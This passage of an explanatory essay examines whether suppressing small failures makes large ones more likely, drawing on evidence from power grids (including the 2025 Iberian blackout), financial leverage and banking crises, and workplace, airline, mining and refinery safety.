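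Nesti and colleagues proposed in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) that the distribution of blackout sizes comes from the distribution of city sizes. This newer explanation requires neither self-organization nor optimised barriers. Demand for electricity roughly follows a power law because city populations do. In their model, planners set line limits to suit each city's demand, and then a random line fails. If the resulting cascade splits the network, some places lose part of their supply.

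Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou (2024), in *Scale-Free Cascading Failures*, proved that this works for any connected network. Very large blackouts nearly always occur in cases where one city has far more demand than all the others together. Whenever the cascade splits the network, the probability of a blackout larger than x is approximately

P(S > x) ≈ Kx^(−α)

for large x, where α is the exponent for city demand and K is a constant. (This α describes the chance of exceeding a size, so it is one less than the exponent of the distribution itself.)

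In this model, stopping small blackouts does not make large ones more frequent, because the grid has no history of upgrades and no slowly shrinking margin. *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version that also covers traffic and other networks. Adding capacity or rerouting flows can lower K, but it generally leaves α unchanged. If a measure halves K, large blackouts of every size become half as frequent.

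Janicka and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little statistical evidence that real power networks organise themselves, in line with doubts Weron and Simonsen raised almost twenty years earlier. This conclusion doesn't refute OPA, because both explanations could contribute. Cities could determine how many people a cascade affects, while loading could determine how often cascades start and how far they spread.

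Tracking loading, upgrades and line outages in grids that adopted better control of small overloads, and in grids that did not, would give better evidence than the size distribution. OPA predicts that better control leads to rising loading and, much later, more large cascades, while the city account predicts neither. Until someone makes that comparison, the increase in large blackouts has been shown only in a model, though one with reasonable assumptions.

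### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, and found no single cause. The panel's diagram of causes includes lines that carried too little power. Heavily loaded lines were not among the main factors.

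The problem was high voltage. A long high-voltage line produces reactive power, the part of an alternating-current grid's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. A line uses more of its own reactive power when it carries more current, so voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines unless other equipment absorbs the surplus.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), several things had weakened that protection in Spain. Many wind and solar plants didn't adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had to connect reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin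 before generators disconnected to avoid damage.

The collapse took less than a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid |
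| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each loss of generators also removed some of the equipment absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Rising voltage drove this cascade, not overloaded lines. Automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, as they would in a shortage of generation, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

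One contributing factor came from the response to a smaller problem. Earlier that day, power had begun to oscillate across the grid, and Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also required operators to disconnect reactors, and they did not reconnect all of them in time.

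This resembles the effect studied in the OPA experiments, but it takes only minutes and requires no growth in demand. The operators gave up some margin against high voltage to gain margin against oscillations. They had good reason to, and the panel does not conclude that leaving the oscillations alone would have prevented the blackout.

Digital Substation reports that calculations that morning had shown the grid to be secure against the loss of any single component. The grid was protected against the main disturbance it was designed for and failed in a way its defences did not cover, which is closer to HOT than to SOC. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote a description of the blackout as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". A single blackout can't decide between theories about the long-run frequency of blackouts, but this one shows that a grid can fail even when it is lightly loaded. OPA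 assumes the same voltage everywhere, so it could not have produced this blackout.

### Reinforcing a grid

In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026), Titz, Kaiser and colleagues studied what might happen as Europe replaces coal and gas with wind and solar power. They took grids that could survive the loss of any one line and removed two lines, repeating this about 1.1 billion times for each level of carbon emissions.

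If emissions fell to zero and the lines stayed as they are, such double failures would cause about ten times as many blackouts as in today's grid. Blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand would be about 100 times as frequent. Power would travel further, which makes cascades more likely, and the grid would have less inertia. Inertia comes from heavy spinning generators, which slow changes in frequency and give operators and automatic systems time to react.

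These increases can be avoided. With emissions at 20% of their 1990 level, reinforcing 12 lines would bring the risk of the largest blackouts back to today's level and cost about €140 million a year. With zero emissions, doing the same would cost less than €2.5 billion a year with more lines, or about €1.1 billion with more inertia.

The result for lines depends on reserving all the new capacity for emergencies, as Titz and colleagues did. If traders use it to send more power over long distances, the grid can end up as heavily loaded as before, and a split can leave larger shortages on one side. A market could use up a new line's margin as soon as the line opens, whereas demand growth in OPA takes years to do so. European rules generally favour full use of available capacity, so keeping some in reserve would require a policy change.

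The study shares OPA's main limitation. In comments for SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026), the electrical engineer Miguel de Simón Martín noted that the study's simplified calculation of power flow can't represent voltage instability. Its estimates therefore don't include the cost of protecting against another blackout like the Iberian one, although some equipment that adds inertia can also help control voltage.

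New lines can even make a grid worse. Power doesn't follow the route a planner would choose, so an extra line may draw power onto other lines that are already heavily loaded. Engineers call this Braess' paradox, after a similar effect in road traffic. *Quantitative comparison of power grid reinforcements* (Hartmann, Ódor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of adding the same number of links to two versions of a model of the Hungarian grid. Doubling the links between closely connected communities worked best overall. Reinforcing the links that had started the largest simulated cascades, the method closest to repairing past failures, worked best only when the grid was weakly coupled.

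Their third method added bypasses around nodes that were poorly synchronised with their neighbours. In one version of the model, this lowered the average line loading from 20.2% to 18.7% of the limit. In the other, which accounted for line length, it raised the loading to 23.2%. The researchers found that ignoring connections to neighbouring countries distorted some results, so their ranking may not hold for Europe as a whole.

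### Splitting a grid

Instead of adding capacity, operators could divide a large grid into regions connected by direct-current links. These links let regions exchange a controlled amount of power without running at the same frequency, so a disturbance in one region spreads less easily to another. Benedek and Ódor (2025), in *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling*, describe an application of OPA to Europe in which splitting the grid this way reduced large cascades at an acceptable cost.

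OPA leaves out the timing of alternating current, so Benedek and Ódor used a model that includes it. Their model of the European grid had 13,478 nodes. They converted only the 36 cables under the Baltic Sea, about 0.2% of all connections, to direct current, which separated Scandinavia's frequency from that of the rest of the continent.

The split improved synchronisation and made cascades smaller under some conditions, but under others the frequencies at different nodes drifted further apart or Braess' paradox appeared. Once the grid had settled, links that adjusted their flow to the difference in frequency worked better than links with a fixed flow, but the grid took much longer to settle with the adjustable links.

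## Finance: calm periods, borrowing and crises

A bank can lose much of its safety margin within weeks by borrowing more, whereas a power grid loses its margin over years as demand grows. A bank's margin is its capital, the money that would be left for its owners if it sold everything it holds and repaid its debts. Losses reduce the capital first, and once it is gone, the bank can't repay everyone. The economist Hyman Minsky argued in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) that long periods of prosperity lead firms and their lenders to reduce their own margins, until the economy amplifies setbacks it would once have absorbed.

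### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky classified borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. In hedge finance, a borrower can pay the interest and repay the loans out of income. In speculative finance, income covers the interest but not the repayments, so the borrower has to replace each loan with a new one when it falls due. In Ponzi finance, income doesn't even cover the interest. The borrower has to sell assets or borrow more to pay it, and its capital shrinks. Banks are speculative by this definition, because they must keep replacing the short-term money that funds their long-term loans. (Minsky's text calls them "hedge units", apparently by a slip.)

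Suppose three firms each owe 100 at 5% interest and must repay 10 this year, so each needs 15. A firm with an income of 16 is in hedge finance, one with an income of 8 is in speculative finance, and one with an income of 3 is in Ponzi finance. If the interest rate rises to 9%, the firm with an income of 8 becomes a Ponzi borrower, although its business is as good as before. Minsky expected this to happen to many firms at once when the authorities restrict money to stop inflation. Those short of cash would then all have to sell assets, and asset prices would probably collapse.

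Minsky stated the hypothesis as two "theorems", though he proved neither in the paper. The first is that an economy is stable under some mixtures of finance and unstable under others, and the second is that long prosperity moves it from a stable mixture to an unstable one. He said little about why prosperity has this effect, but he described some of the pressures. Banks make money by lending, so they keep inventing new kinds of loan. Bankers' scepticism restrains enthusiastic businessmen, but it is presumably hard to stay sceptical after years in which nearly everyone has repaid. For a while, the extra lending also helps firms repay their earlier loans, because the investment it finances creates profits.

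In Minsky's hypothesis, debt is the load that builds up during calm periods, whether the calm comes from suppressing small failures, from good luck or from good policy.

### A bank that borrows more when prices are calm

Suppose a bank borrows until a typical price move would cost it 20% of its capital. If its capital is 10 and typical moves are 2%, it can hold assets worth 100. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is then 10, and a 10% fall in prices wipes out its capital. If typical moves shrink to 1%, the same rule lets the bank hold assets worth 200. Its leverage is then 20, and a 5% fall wipes out its capital.

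This seems to show that calm makes ruin more likely, but the argument has a hidden premise. If a typical move is σ, the bank's leverage is 0.2/σ, and the fall that ruins it is

1 / leverage = 5σ

The bank therefore always fails after a price fall five times the size of a typical move. If every price move shrinks by half, a 5% fall becomes as rare as a 10% fall was before, so the bank is no more likely to fail. Failure becomes more likely only if rare shocks shrink proportionally less than everyday moves.

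The size of the effect depends on how quickly price moves become rarer as they get larger. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) cites measurements for American shares in which the frequency of price moves beyond a given size is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of that size. Falls of more than 5% would then be about eight times as frequent as falls of more than 10%. The table applies this relationship to the bank after everyday moves have halved.

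| What happens to rare falls | Frequency of ruin compared with before |
|---|---|
| They shrink by 60% | About half |
| They shrink by half | The same |
| They shrink by a quarter | 3.4 times |
| They don't shrink | 8 times |

The bank could avoid the problem by keeping its leverage at 10 during the calm. Many financial firms instead limit their value at risk, an estimate of the loss they have only a given small chance of exceeding. A firm with such a limit can borrow more when volatility (the size of typical price moves) is low, and has to cut back when volatility rises (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015, *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*). The Basel II international bank rules encouraged banks to use calculations of this kind.

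American broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and for themselves, behaved much like the bank in the example. Their leverage rose in the years before the 2008 crisis as expected volatility fell, and they halved it within a quarter once the crisis came. Aymanns and colleagues treat this as anecdotal evidence, since broker-dealers borrow far more than ordinary banks and many other things changed in those years.

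### The volatility paradox

Rare shocks might not shrink, because borrowing itself creates them. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, by Brunnermeier and Sannikov, describes a model in which this happens. Experts in the model use machines and buildings more productively than households do, but can finance them only with debt and their own capital. After heavy losses, experts have to sell assets to households, who will pay less for them. The lower price causes the experts further losses, so they sell again. If each round of losses causes another round φ times as large, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the original loss. With φ = 0.5 the loss doubles, and with φ = 0.9 it grows tenfold.

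Brunnermeier and Sannikov varied the outside risk, which comes from shocks to the economy, and calculated how much more risk the market's own reactions added to prices. They also calculated how often experts have to sell some of their assets to households, which counts as a crisis in the table.

| Outside risk | Highest added risk | Share of time in crisis | Expected time until a crisis (model units) |
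|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.2% | 24.2 |
| 5% | 6.69% | 6.8% | 31.8 |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.4% | 26.4 |
| 0.2% | 6.36% | 3.1% | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.1% | 3.1 |

Outside risk falls by a factor of 100 in the table, but the highest added risk barely changes. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox. When outside risk is low, experts pay out more of their profits and keep less capital, so a smaller loss can start the forced sales.

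In the table, reducing outside risk from 10% to 1% cuts the time in crisis by about three quarters, so the table doesn't show that calm is harmful overall. Reducing risk below 1% barely lowers the time in crisis, which stays at about 3%, but crises start much sooner, so they must also be shorter. The model therefore supports the claim that calm can make crises more frequent, but only when outside risk is already very low.

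Another version of the model is closer to a case of suppressing small failures. In it, each expert can also suffer a sudden loss that affects nobody else, and lenders charge borrowers for the cost of investigating defaults. If experts insure one another against these losses, the defaults stop, borrowing becomes cheaper, and the experts borrow much more. With outside risk of 1% and one assumption about lenders' costs, the experts' capital in normal times falls from 71% of their assets to 16%.

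The insurance doesn't help with losses that hit everyone at once, and the experts now have far less capital to absorb them. The economy becomes less stable because experts now fail together instead of individually. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, such insurance still always increases welfare if regulation also makes experts keep enough capital.

### Rules that make everyone sell together

Thurner and colleagues simulated a market in which funds buy an asset when its price is below its underlying value, while other traders buy and sell almost at random. A bank lends to the funds but caps their leverage. If the funds don't borrow, they steady the market by buying when the price falls, and price changes roughly follow a bell curve.

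A fund that has reached its leverage cap must instead sell when the price falls. Suppose the cap is 10 and the fund has 100 of its own money and assets worth 1,000. A 1% fall in price costs it 10, which leaves 90 of its own money and assets worth 990. Its leverage is now 11, so it must sell assets worth 90, nine times its loss, to get back to the cap. When several funds do this together, the price falls further and they have to sell more.

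With a cap of 10, small price changes made up a larger share of all changes than they did without borrowing, but large falls became far more common and roughly followed a power law. Borrowing therefore calmed ordinary trading but made the largest falls larger. The crashes typically began with an ordinary change in the other traders' demand. As in the sandpile, the trigger mattered less than the load that had built up, which here was the funds' borrowing.

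This model also offers a reason for Minsky's drift towards riskier finance. Between crashes, the funds that borrowed most earned the highest returns and attracted the most new money. Average leverage rose gradually until a crash wiped out most of the heaviest borrowers. Thurner and colleagues tested this by capping leverage at 3 for nine funds and varying the cap for a tenth fund. The tenth fund earned more for its investors when it could borrow more than the others.

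They then had the bank lower its cap on leverage whenever prices had recently been volatile. Applied to every fund, this rule increased the number of defaults when the highest permitted leverage was between 7 and 15, although it is a sensible precaution for one bank lending to one fund. The rule caused the additional defaults by making the funds sell at the same bad moment. Extra borrowing was not the cause, because the variable cap was never higher than the fixed one it replaced.

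*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013) compared a fixed leverage cap with two stricter policies. One imitated Basel II. Under the other, banks fully insured their loans to funds against losses and charged the funds for the insurance. Both policies reduced defaults when leverage was low but increased them when it was high. No group in the model did best under the Basel II policy. The review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) attributes the harm at high leverage to funds all needing to reduce their debts at the same time.

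In Aymanns and colleagues' model, a bank that borrows more when recent volatility is low shares a market with a fund that doesn't borrow. With roughly realistic settings, prices rose slowly through long calm periods and crashed about every 10 to 15 years. The bank's borrowing rule was still the best policy when outside shocks were large and the bank was small and had little debt. For a large or heavily indebted bank, nearly constant leverage worked better. Reversing the rule, so that banks borrow more when volatility rises, could also destabilise the market. Risk fell dramatically if the bank adjusted its borrowing more slowly.

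Leverage alone may not be enough to produce crashes. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) simulated a market in which leverage made extreme price moves much more common only when the price was weakly pulled back towards its underlying value. When this pull was weakest, the power-law exponent fell from 6.5 to 2.3 as leverage rose, and a lower exponent means that extreme moves are more frequent. Thurner and colleagues also attributed the clustering of turbulent days to leverage, but in the 2026 model the clustering came from the weak pull and hardly changed with leverage.

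### Calm markets and banking crises since 1800

*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested whether banking crises tend to follow calm periods in real markets. The researchers combined monthly share prices from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, with records of 259 banking crises up to 2010. For each year, they calculated how far a country's volatility was above or below its own trend, which they estimated using only earlier data. They then averaged these deviations over the previous five years and controlled for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

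After these adjustments, a long spell of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility didn't. When volatility was below trend, a further 1% decrease went with a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis. The increase was only 0.64% when Danielsson and colleagues used volatility from the previous year alone, and 0.84% when they used ten years. They suggest that people need several years of calm before they take more risk, but eventually stop seeing the calm as unusual.

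Low volatility was a useful but imperfect warning of crises. It scored 76% on a measure of prediction where a coin toss scores 50% and a perfect forecast scores 100%. It also tended to precede lending booms in data from 37 countries and higher leverage among financial firms in data from 31. Both are steps in Minsky's account of how calm leads to a crisis.

The relationship did not hold in every period. Danielsson and colleagues found no relationship between 1800 and 1913, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships whose owners had different incentives. They also found none in 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006, perhaps because that sample contained few crises, but they did find one in the same countries over the full two centuries.

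This is good evidence that long calm raises the risk of a crisis in modern economies, but only indirect evidence about suppressing small failures. Share prices can be calm for many reasons, and the study didn't count small bank failures. It did find that a crisis was less likely in a country that had been through one in the previous five years. Perhaps crises clear away debt or make people cautious. But these were large failures, so the result doesn't show that small ones have the same benefit.

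Officials have looked for the same warning signs. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report*, subtitled *Shifting Ground beneath the Calm*, warned that the prices of risky assets were well above what economic fundamentals could justify, and that this made a disorderly fall more likely.

### Rescues and the risks they invite

Expected rescues can make large failures more likely even when markets are turbulent. If lenders believe that the government will repay them after a crash, they have little reason to charge risky borrowers more. This is an example of moral hazard, in which protection against a loss weakens the incentive to avoid it.

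*Systemic Crises and Growth* (Ranciere, Tornell and Westermann, 2005) models an economy in which the government repays lenders only if a majority of firms fail together. Suppose a firm borrows 100 at 5% interest and there is a 10% chance of a general crash. If the firm chooses a safe project, it always repays 105. If it chooses a project that fails in a crash, it repays 94.5 on average. Lenders still charge 5% because the government repays them in a crash.

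The arrangement works only if most other firms fail at the same time, because the government gives nothing to the lenders of a firm that fails alone. Firms therefore have a reason to take the same risks as one another. This makes large failures more likely without any suppression of small ones. Rescuing lenders after every individual failure would not restore caution either, because they would get their money back whatever the firm did.

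The risk also has a benefit in this model. In countries where creditors have some trouble enforcing contracts, firms can't borrow enough to fund every profitable investment. Expected rescues let them borrow more. As a result, average growth can be higher despite the crashes, even though each risky project earns less on average than a safe one.

To test the link, Ranciere and colleagues studied 58 countries from 1961 to 2000. They measured the skewness of credit growth, which is negative when credit usually grows steadily but occasionally collapses. Countries with more negative skewness grew faster. Between 1980 and 2002, income per person rose by 162% in Thailand, which had lending booms and a severe crisis, and by 114% in India, which grew more steadily. The researchers estimated that risk-taking accounted for about a third of this difference in growth.

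Westermann, one of the original authors, retested the result with Steinkamp in *Systemic Crisis and Growth Revisited* (2018), adding the years 2001 to 2010, which included the global financial crisis. The estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, and by then India had overtaken Thailand. The relationship still held in countries with open financial markets and moderately good contract enforcement. There, strict limits on borrowing might prevent some crises but also slow growth, though the data can't establish that the risk-taking caused the growth.

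Government help has advantages even in theories that stress its dangers. Minsky thought government support had made a collapse of profits like that of 1929–33 much less likely, though it might bring more inflation. Brunnermeier and Sannikov warn that recapitalising banks in a crisis can encourage risk-taking beforehand, but in their model welfare can improve significantly if a regulator takes on only the most extreme losses.

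### When a small failure starts a panic

Letting small firms fail may make lenders more careful, but it can also frighten them into withdrawing from sound firms. A bank keeps little cash because it lends most of its deposits for years at a time. If all depositors want their money at once, even a sound bank may have to sell its loans at a loss and fail. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first. When one bank fails, depositors at similar banks may expect a run on theirs and withdraw their money, so one small failure can lead to many more.

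About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance probably wasn't the only reason for the drop, since many of the weakest banks had already closed and the government had put capital into others. But it removed most depositors' reason to run, and runs on insured banks remained rare for decades.

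Runs can still happen when deposits are uninsured. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Regulators closed the bank, and two days later they closed Signature Bank. To keep the panic from spreading, they promised to repay every depositor at both banks, but they left shareholders to bear their own losses. Large depositors thus learned that they might be repaid even without insurance.

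The American savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, show the danger of insuring deposits at lenders with too little capital. Rising interest rates had left many of them insolvent by the early 1980s. Insured depositors kept funding them, and some of the associations made risky investments in the hope of recovering. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Without deposit insurance, runs would have closed some of them earlier, while their losses were smaller.

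Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance tended to have more banking crises, especially where institutions were weak. Deposit insurance can therefore stop one kind of cascade, the bank run, while adding to the risks that cause another. Its effect depends partly on how much capital banks must hold, because capital gives their owners something to lose. Brunnermeier and Sannikov recommend that regulators encourage financial firms to build up capital in good times, and that they relax capital requirements in bad times so that firms don't all have to sell assets during a crisis.

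## Workplace and airline safety: do minor accidents predict disasters?

Safety managers in factories, mines and airlines have long valued small accidents as warnings. Many also believe that cutting minor accidents will cut major ones in proportion. If they are right, suppressing small failures makes disasters rarer.

### Heinrich's triangle

Heinrich, who proposed the shared-cause hypothesis, estimated in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reports that the estimate came from about 50,000 incidents, but that nobody has the original data needed to check how Heinrich sorted the incidents.

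On the shared-cause reading, a manager who halves the bottom of the triangle also halves the top. A stable ratio doesn't prove this. Suppose a company's employees do two kinds of work, one with hand tools and one at height:

| | Minor injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 900 | 1 |
| Work at height | 100 | 9 |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 10 |
| After preventing 90% of hand-tool accidents | 190 | 9.1 |
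| After preventing 90% of accidents at height | 910 | 1.9 |

The company will record about 100 minor injuries per death as long as its mix of work stays the same. If its managers target the most common injuries, they prevent 81% of the minor injuries but only 9% of the deaths. If they target work at height, they prevent 9% of the minor injuries and 81% of the deaths. Minor and fatal accidents have the same causes within each kind of work, but the company-wide ratio can't be used to predict what a safety measure will do.

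American workplaces look a little like the hand-tool case. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recorded injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190. The death figure is a count, so it rises when more people have jobs. Deaths still fell over the whole period, from about 6,300 in 1993, but by much less than the injury rate.

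### Where injuries are rare and deaths common

Some studies have found that fatal and non-fatal accident rates move in opposite directions. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, studied Finland from 1977 to 1991 and found that the fatality rate in construction tended to be higher when the non-fatal accident rate was lower. They compared national figures from different years rather than safer building sites with less safe ones. Over only fifteen years, the state of the economy or a change in reporting could move both rates.

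Mendeloff and Burns (2013), in *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa*, reported the same pattern in construction across American states. States with low injury rates and high death rates were more likely to be in the South and to have low wages, few unions and low compensation for injured workers, according to Safety+Health's *Study finds inverse relationship between injury, fatality rates*. States with high injury rates and low death rates carried out more workplace inspections.

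Under-reporting is a more likely explanation than injuries protecting these workers. CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* explains that the figures for non-fatal injuries come from employers' reports, while a separate census counts deaths. An employer can leave out a sprained wrist far more easily than a death. Workers also have more reason to report an injury where compensation is generous.

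Suppose one state has 1,000 injuries and 10 deaths, and employers report 80% of the injuries. A second state of the same size has 1,500 injuries and 15 deaths, but employers report only 40% of the injuries. The official figures show 800 injuries in the first state and 600 in the second. The second state seems to have fewer injuries and more deaths, although it actually has 50% more of both.

Nobody has shown that differences in reporting account for the whole pattern. Mendeloff told EHS Today that compensation benefits explained "only part" of it. But when reporting differs this much between places, a negative correlation is poor evidence that preventing injuries causes deaths.

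### Airline incidents and passenger deaths

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang looked for Heinrich's relationship among airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They measured safety by the chance that a passenger dies on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate it, they added up the fraction of passengers killed on each flight and divided by the number of flights, so a crash that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2. For the large, long-established American airlines, the risk between 1987 and 1996 was about 1 in 6.5 million.

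Among major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, death risk had a slightly negative correlation with both incidents (−0.10) and serious non-fatal accidents (−0.34), where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If minor incidents predicted disasters, the correlations should have been positive. Changes over time didn't fit Heinrich's theory either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled, while the death risk fell by two-thirds.

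These correlations are too weak to support the opposite conclusion. With ten airlines, for example, a negative correlation must be stronger than about −0.63 to pass the usual test of significance. The death risks also depended mostly on luck. The long-established airlines had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in ten years, and USAir accounted for more than half of the total risk. Barnett and Wang calculated that chance alone would give one airline that large a share about 11% of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

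Barnett and Wang concluded that counts of non-fatal events don't help measure an airline's current safety. They still thought specialists should study every such event to prevent it from happening again. An airline can learn something useful about engines from an engine failure even if the number of engine failures doesn't predict its next crash.

### Roof falls in American mines

Yorio and Moore used much more data, from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

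| Event in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury that needed more than first aid | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The first column supports Heinrich, but much of the relationship arises because mines with more workers have more injuries of every kind and more deaths. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events that hurt nobody still did.

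Events without injuries predicted deaths better than ordinary injuries did. Per hour worked, events without injury were nearly seven times as frequent in mines that had a death the following year as in other mines, while injuries with lost days were only about twice as frequent. This may be because the law requires mines to report an event without injury only if it is of a dangerous kind, such as a fire, an explosion or a flood. About three quarters of these reports concerned rock that fell unexpectedly from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone.

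The result also depends on how researchers classify injuries. When Yorio and Moore counted lost days instead of injuries, mines that lost up to 16 days in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none, after allowing for hours worked. In mines that lost more than 100 days, the odds of a death were 2.69 times as high.

The study doesn't show how many deaths a safety programme would prevent. Mines with worse rock would have more roof falls and more deaths however well managers dealt with minor injuries. Yorio and Moore expect a reduction in small accidents to reduce deaths by an unknown proportion, which is plausible for roof falls but less so for cut fingers. The results do count against the idea that fewer small accidents lead to more deaths, at least within a year. The analysis would not detect a danger that took a decade to build up.

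### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that processed petrol ingredients. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without letting any out. The indicator showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180, according to the 2007 report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

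Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to one of BP's top executives. BP counted a death the same as any other recorded injury, so a death barely changed the rate. Meanwhile, leaks and other releases of material from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

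An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker also concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. Leveson, an engineer who served on the panel, calls workplace safety and the safety of whole systems "almost totally different fields" in *Safety III* (2020). A harness can protect a worker from a fall, but it doesn't fix a corroded pipe or a broken level indicator.

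The injury rate didn't measure the risk of an explosion, but that doesn't mean preventing injuries caused the explosion. If more workers had fallen off ladders in 2004, the tower would have been just as likely to overfill, unless the extra injuries had changed what managers did.

A worse injury rate at the refinery could have led BP's executives to intervene. The federal safety regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and it carried out very few full inspections of process hazards. The low rate may therefore have made an explosion more likely by reassuring people who relied on it. BP could have avoided that effect, without letting anyone get hurt, by also judging the refinery on its leaks and overdue repairs.

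Protection may also have moved from rare hazards to common ones, as in the HOT budget example. The refinery's safety campaigns and rewards focused on personal injuries. In 2003, managers stopped counting overdue process-safety work when they calculated bonuses. The share of process-safety work finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. But the CSB also blames years of cost-cutting, including a 25% budget cut in 1999, and it doesn't suggest that BP made those cuts to pay for injury prevention.

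The refinery had not suppressed the small failures most like the explosion. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight earlier incidents, and BP or the previous owner had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level indicator in more than three quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report these deviations. A business plan from March 2005 contained the warning that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The explosion therefore fits the shared-cause hypothesis quite well if the minor accidents counted are releases and overfilled towers rather than sprains.

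### Amalberti's argument against removing the last errors

René Amalberti, a French physician who worked on flight safety, made a more direct case that suppressing small failures can do harm. In *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001), he argued that measures that improve an ordinary system can backfire in one that is already extremely safe. The argument goes roughly as follows:

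1. In an extremely safe system, accidents are so rare and so unlike one another that each provides little guidance on how to prevent the next.
2. Managers therefore collect reports of smaller and smaller errors, and try to eliminate those errors with more rules and automatic protection.
3. This prevents few accidents, because the ones that remain come from unusual combinations of events that are harmless on their own.
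4. Small errors are useful to the people who make them. By noticing and correcting errors, operators learn how close they are to danger and how to recover.
5. More rules and automation deprive operators of this experience and make the system harder to understand.
6. Beyond some level of safety, eliminating more errors therefore does more harm than good.

Amalberti expected safety to level off at around five disasters per ten million units of exposure, such as flights.

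Norwegian railway data give some support to the claims about incident reports. Elvik and Voll, who took up Amalberti's argument, found about 500 reported incidents for every accident. Trains passed stop signals nearly 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, most often because a faulty signal had turned red on a clear track. None of the thousands of such events after 2000 led to a collision, so an analyst who read all these reports would learn much more about faulty signals than about how trains collide.

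There is also evidence that people adapt to protection. Norwegian trains brake automatically if they approach a stop signal too fast, and one driver told researchers about using this "now and then for automatic stopping". Safety rules can create new dangers. In 1993, a driver set off in a diesel locomotive with the parking brake still on, noticed smoke after about 10 kilometres and got out to release it. The locomotive rolled backwards and hit a local train, killing several people.

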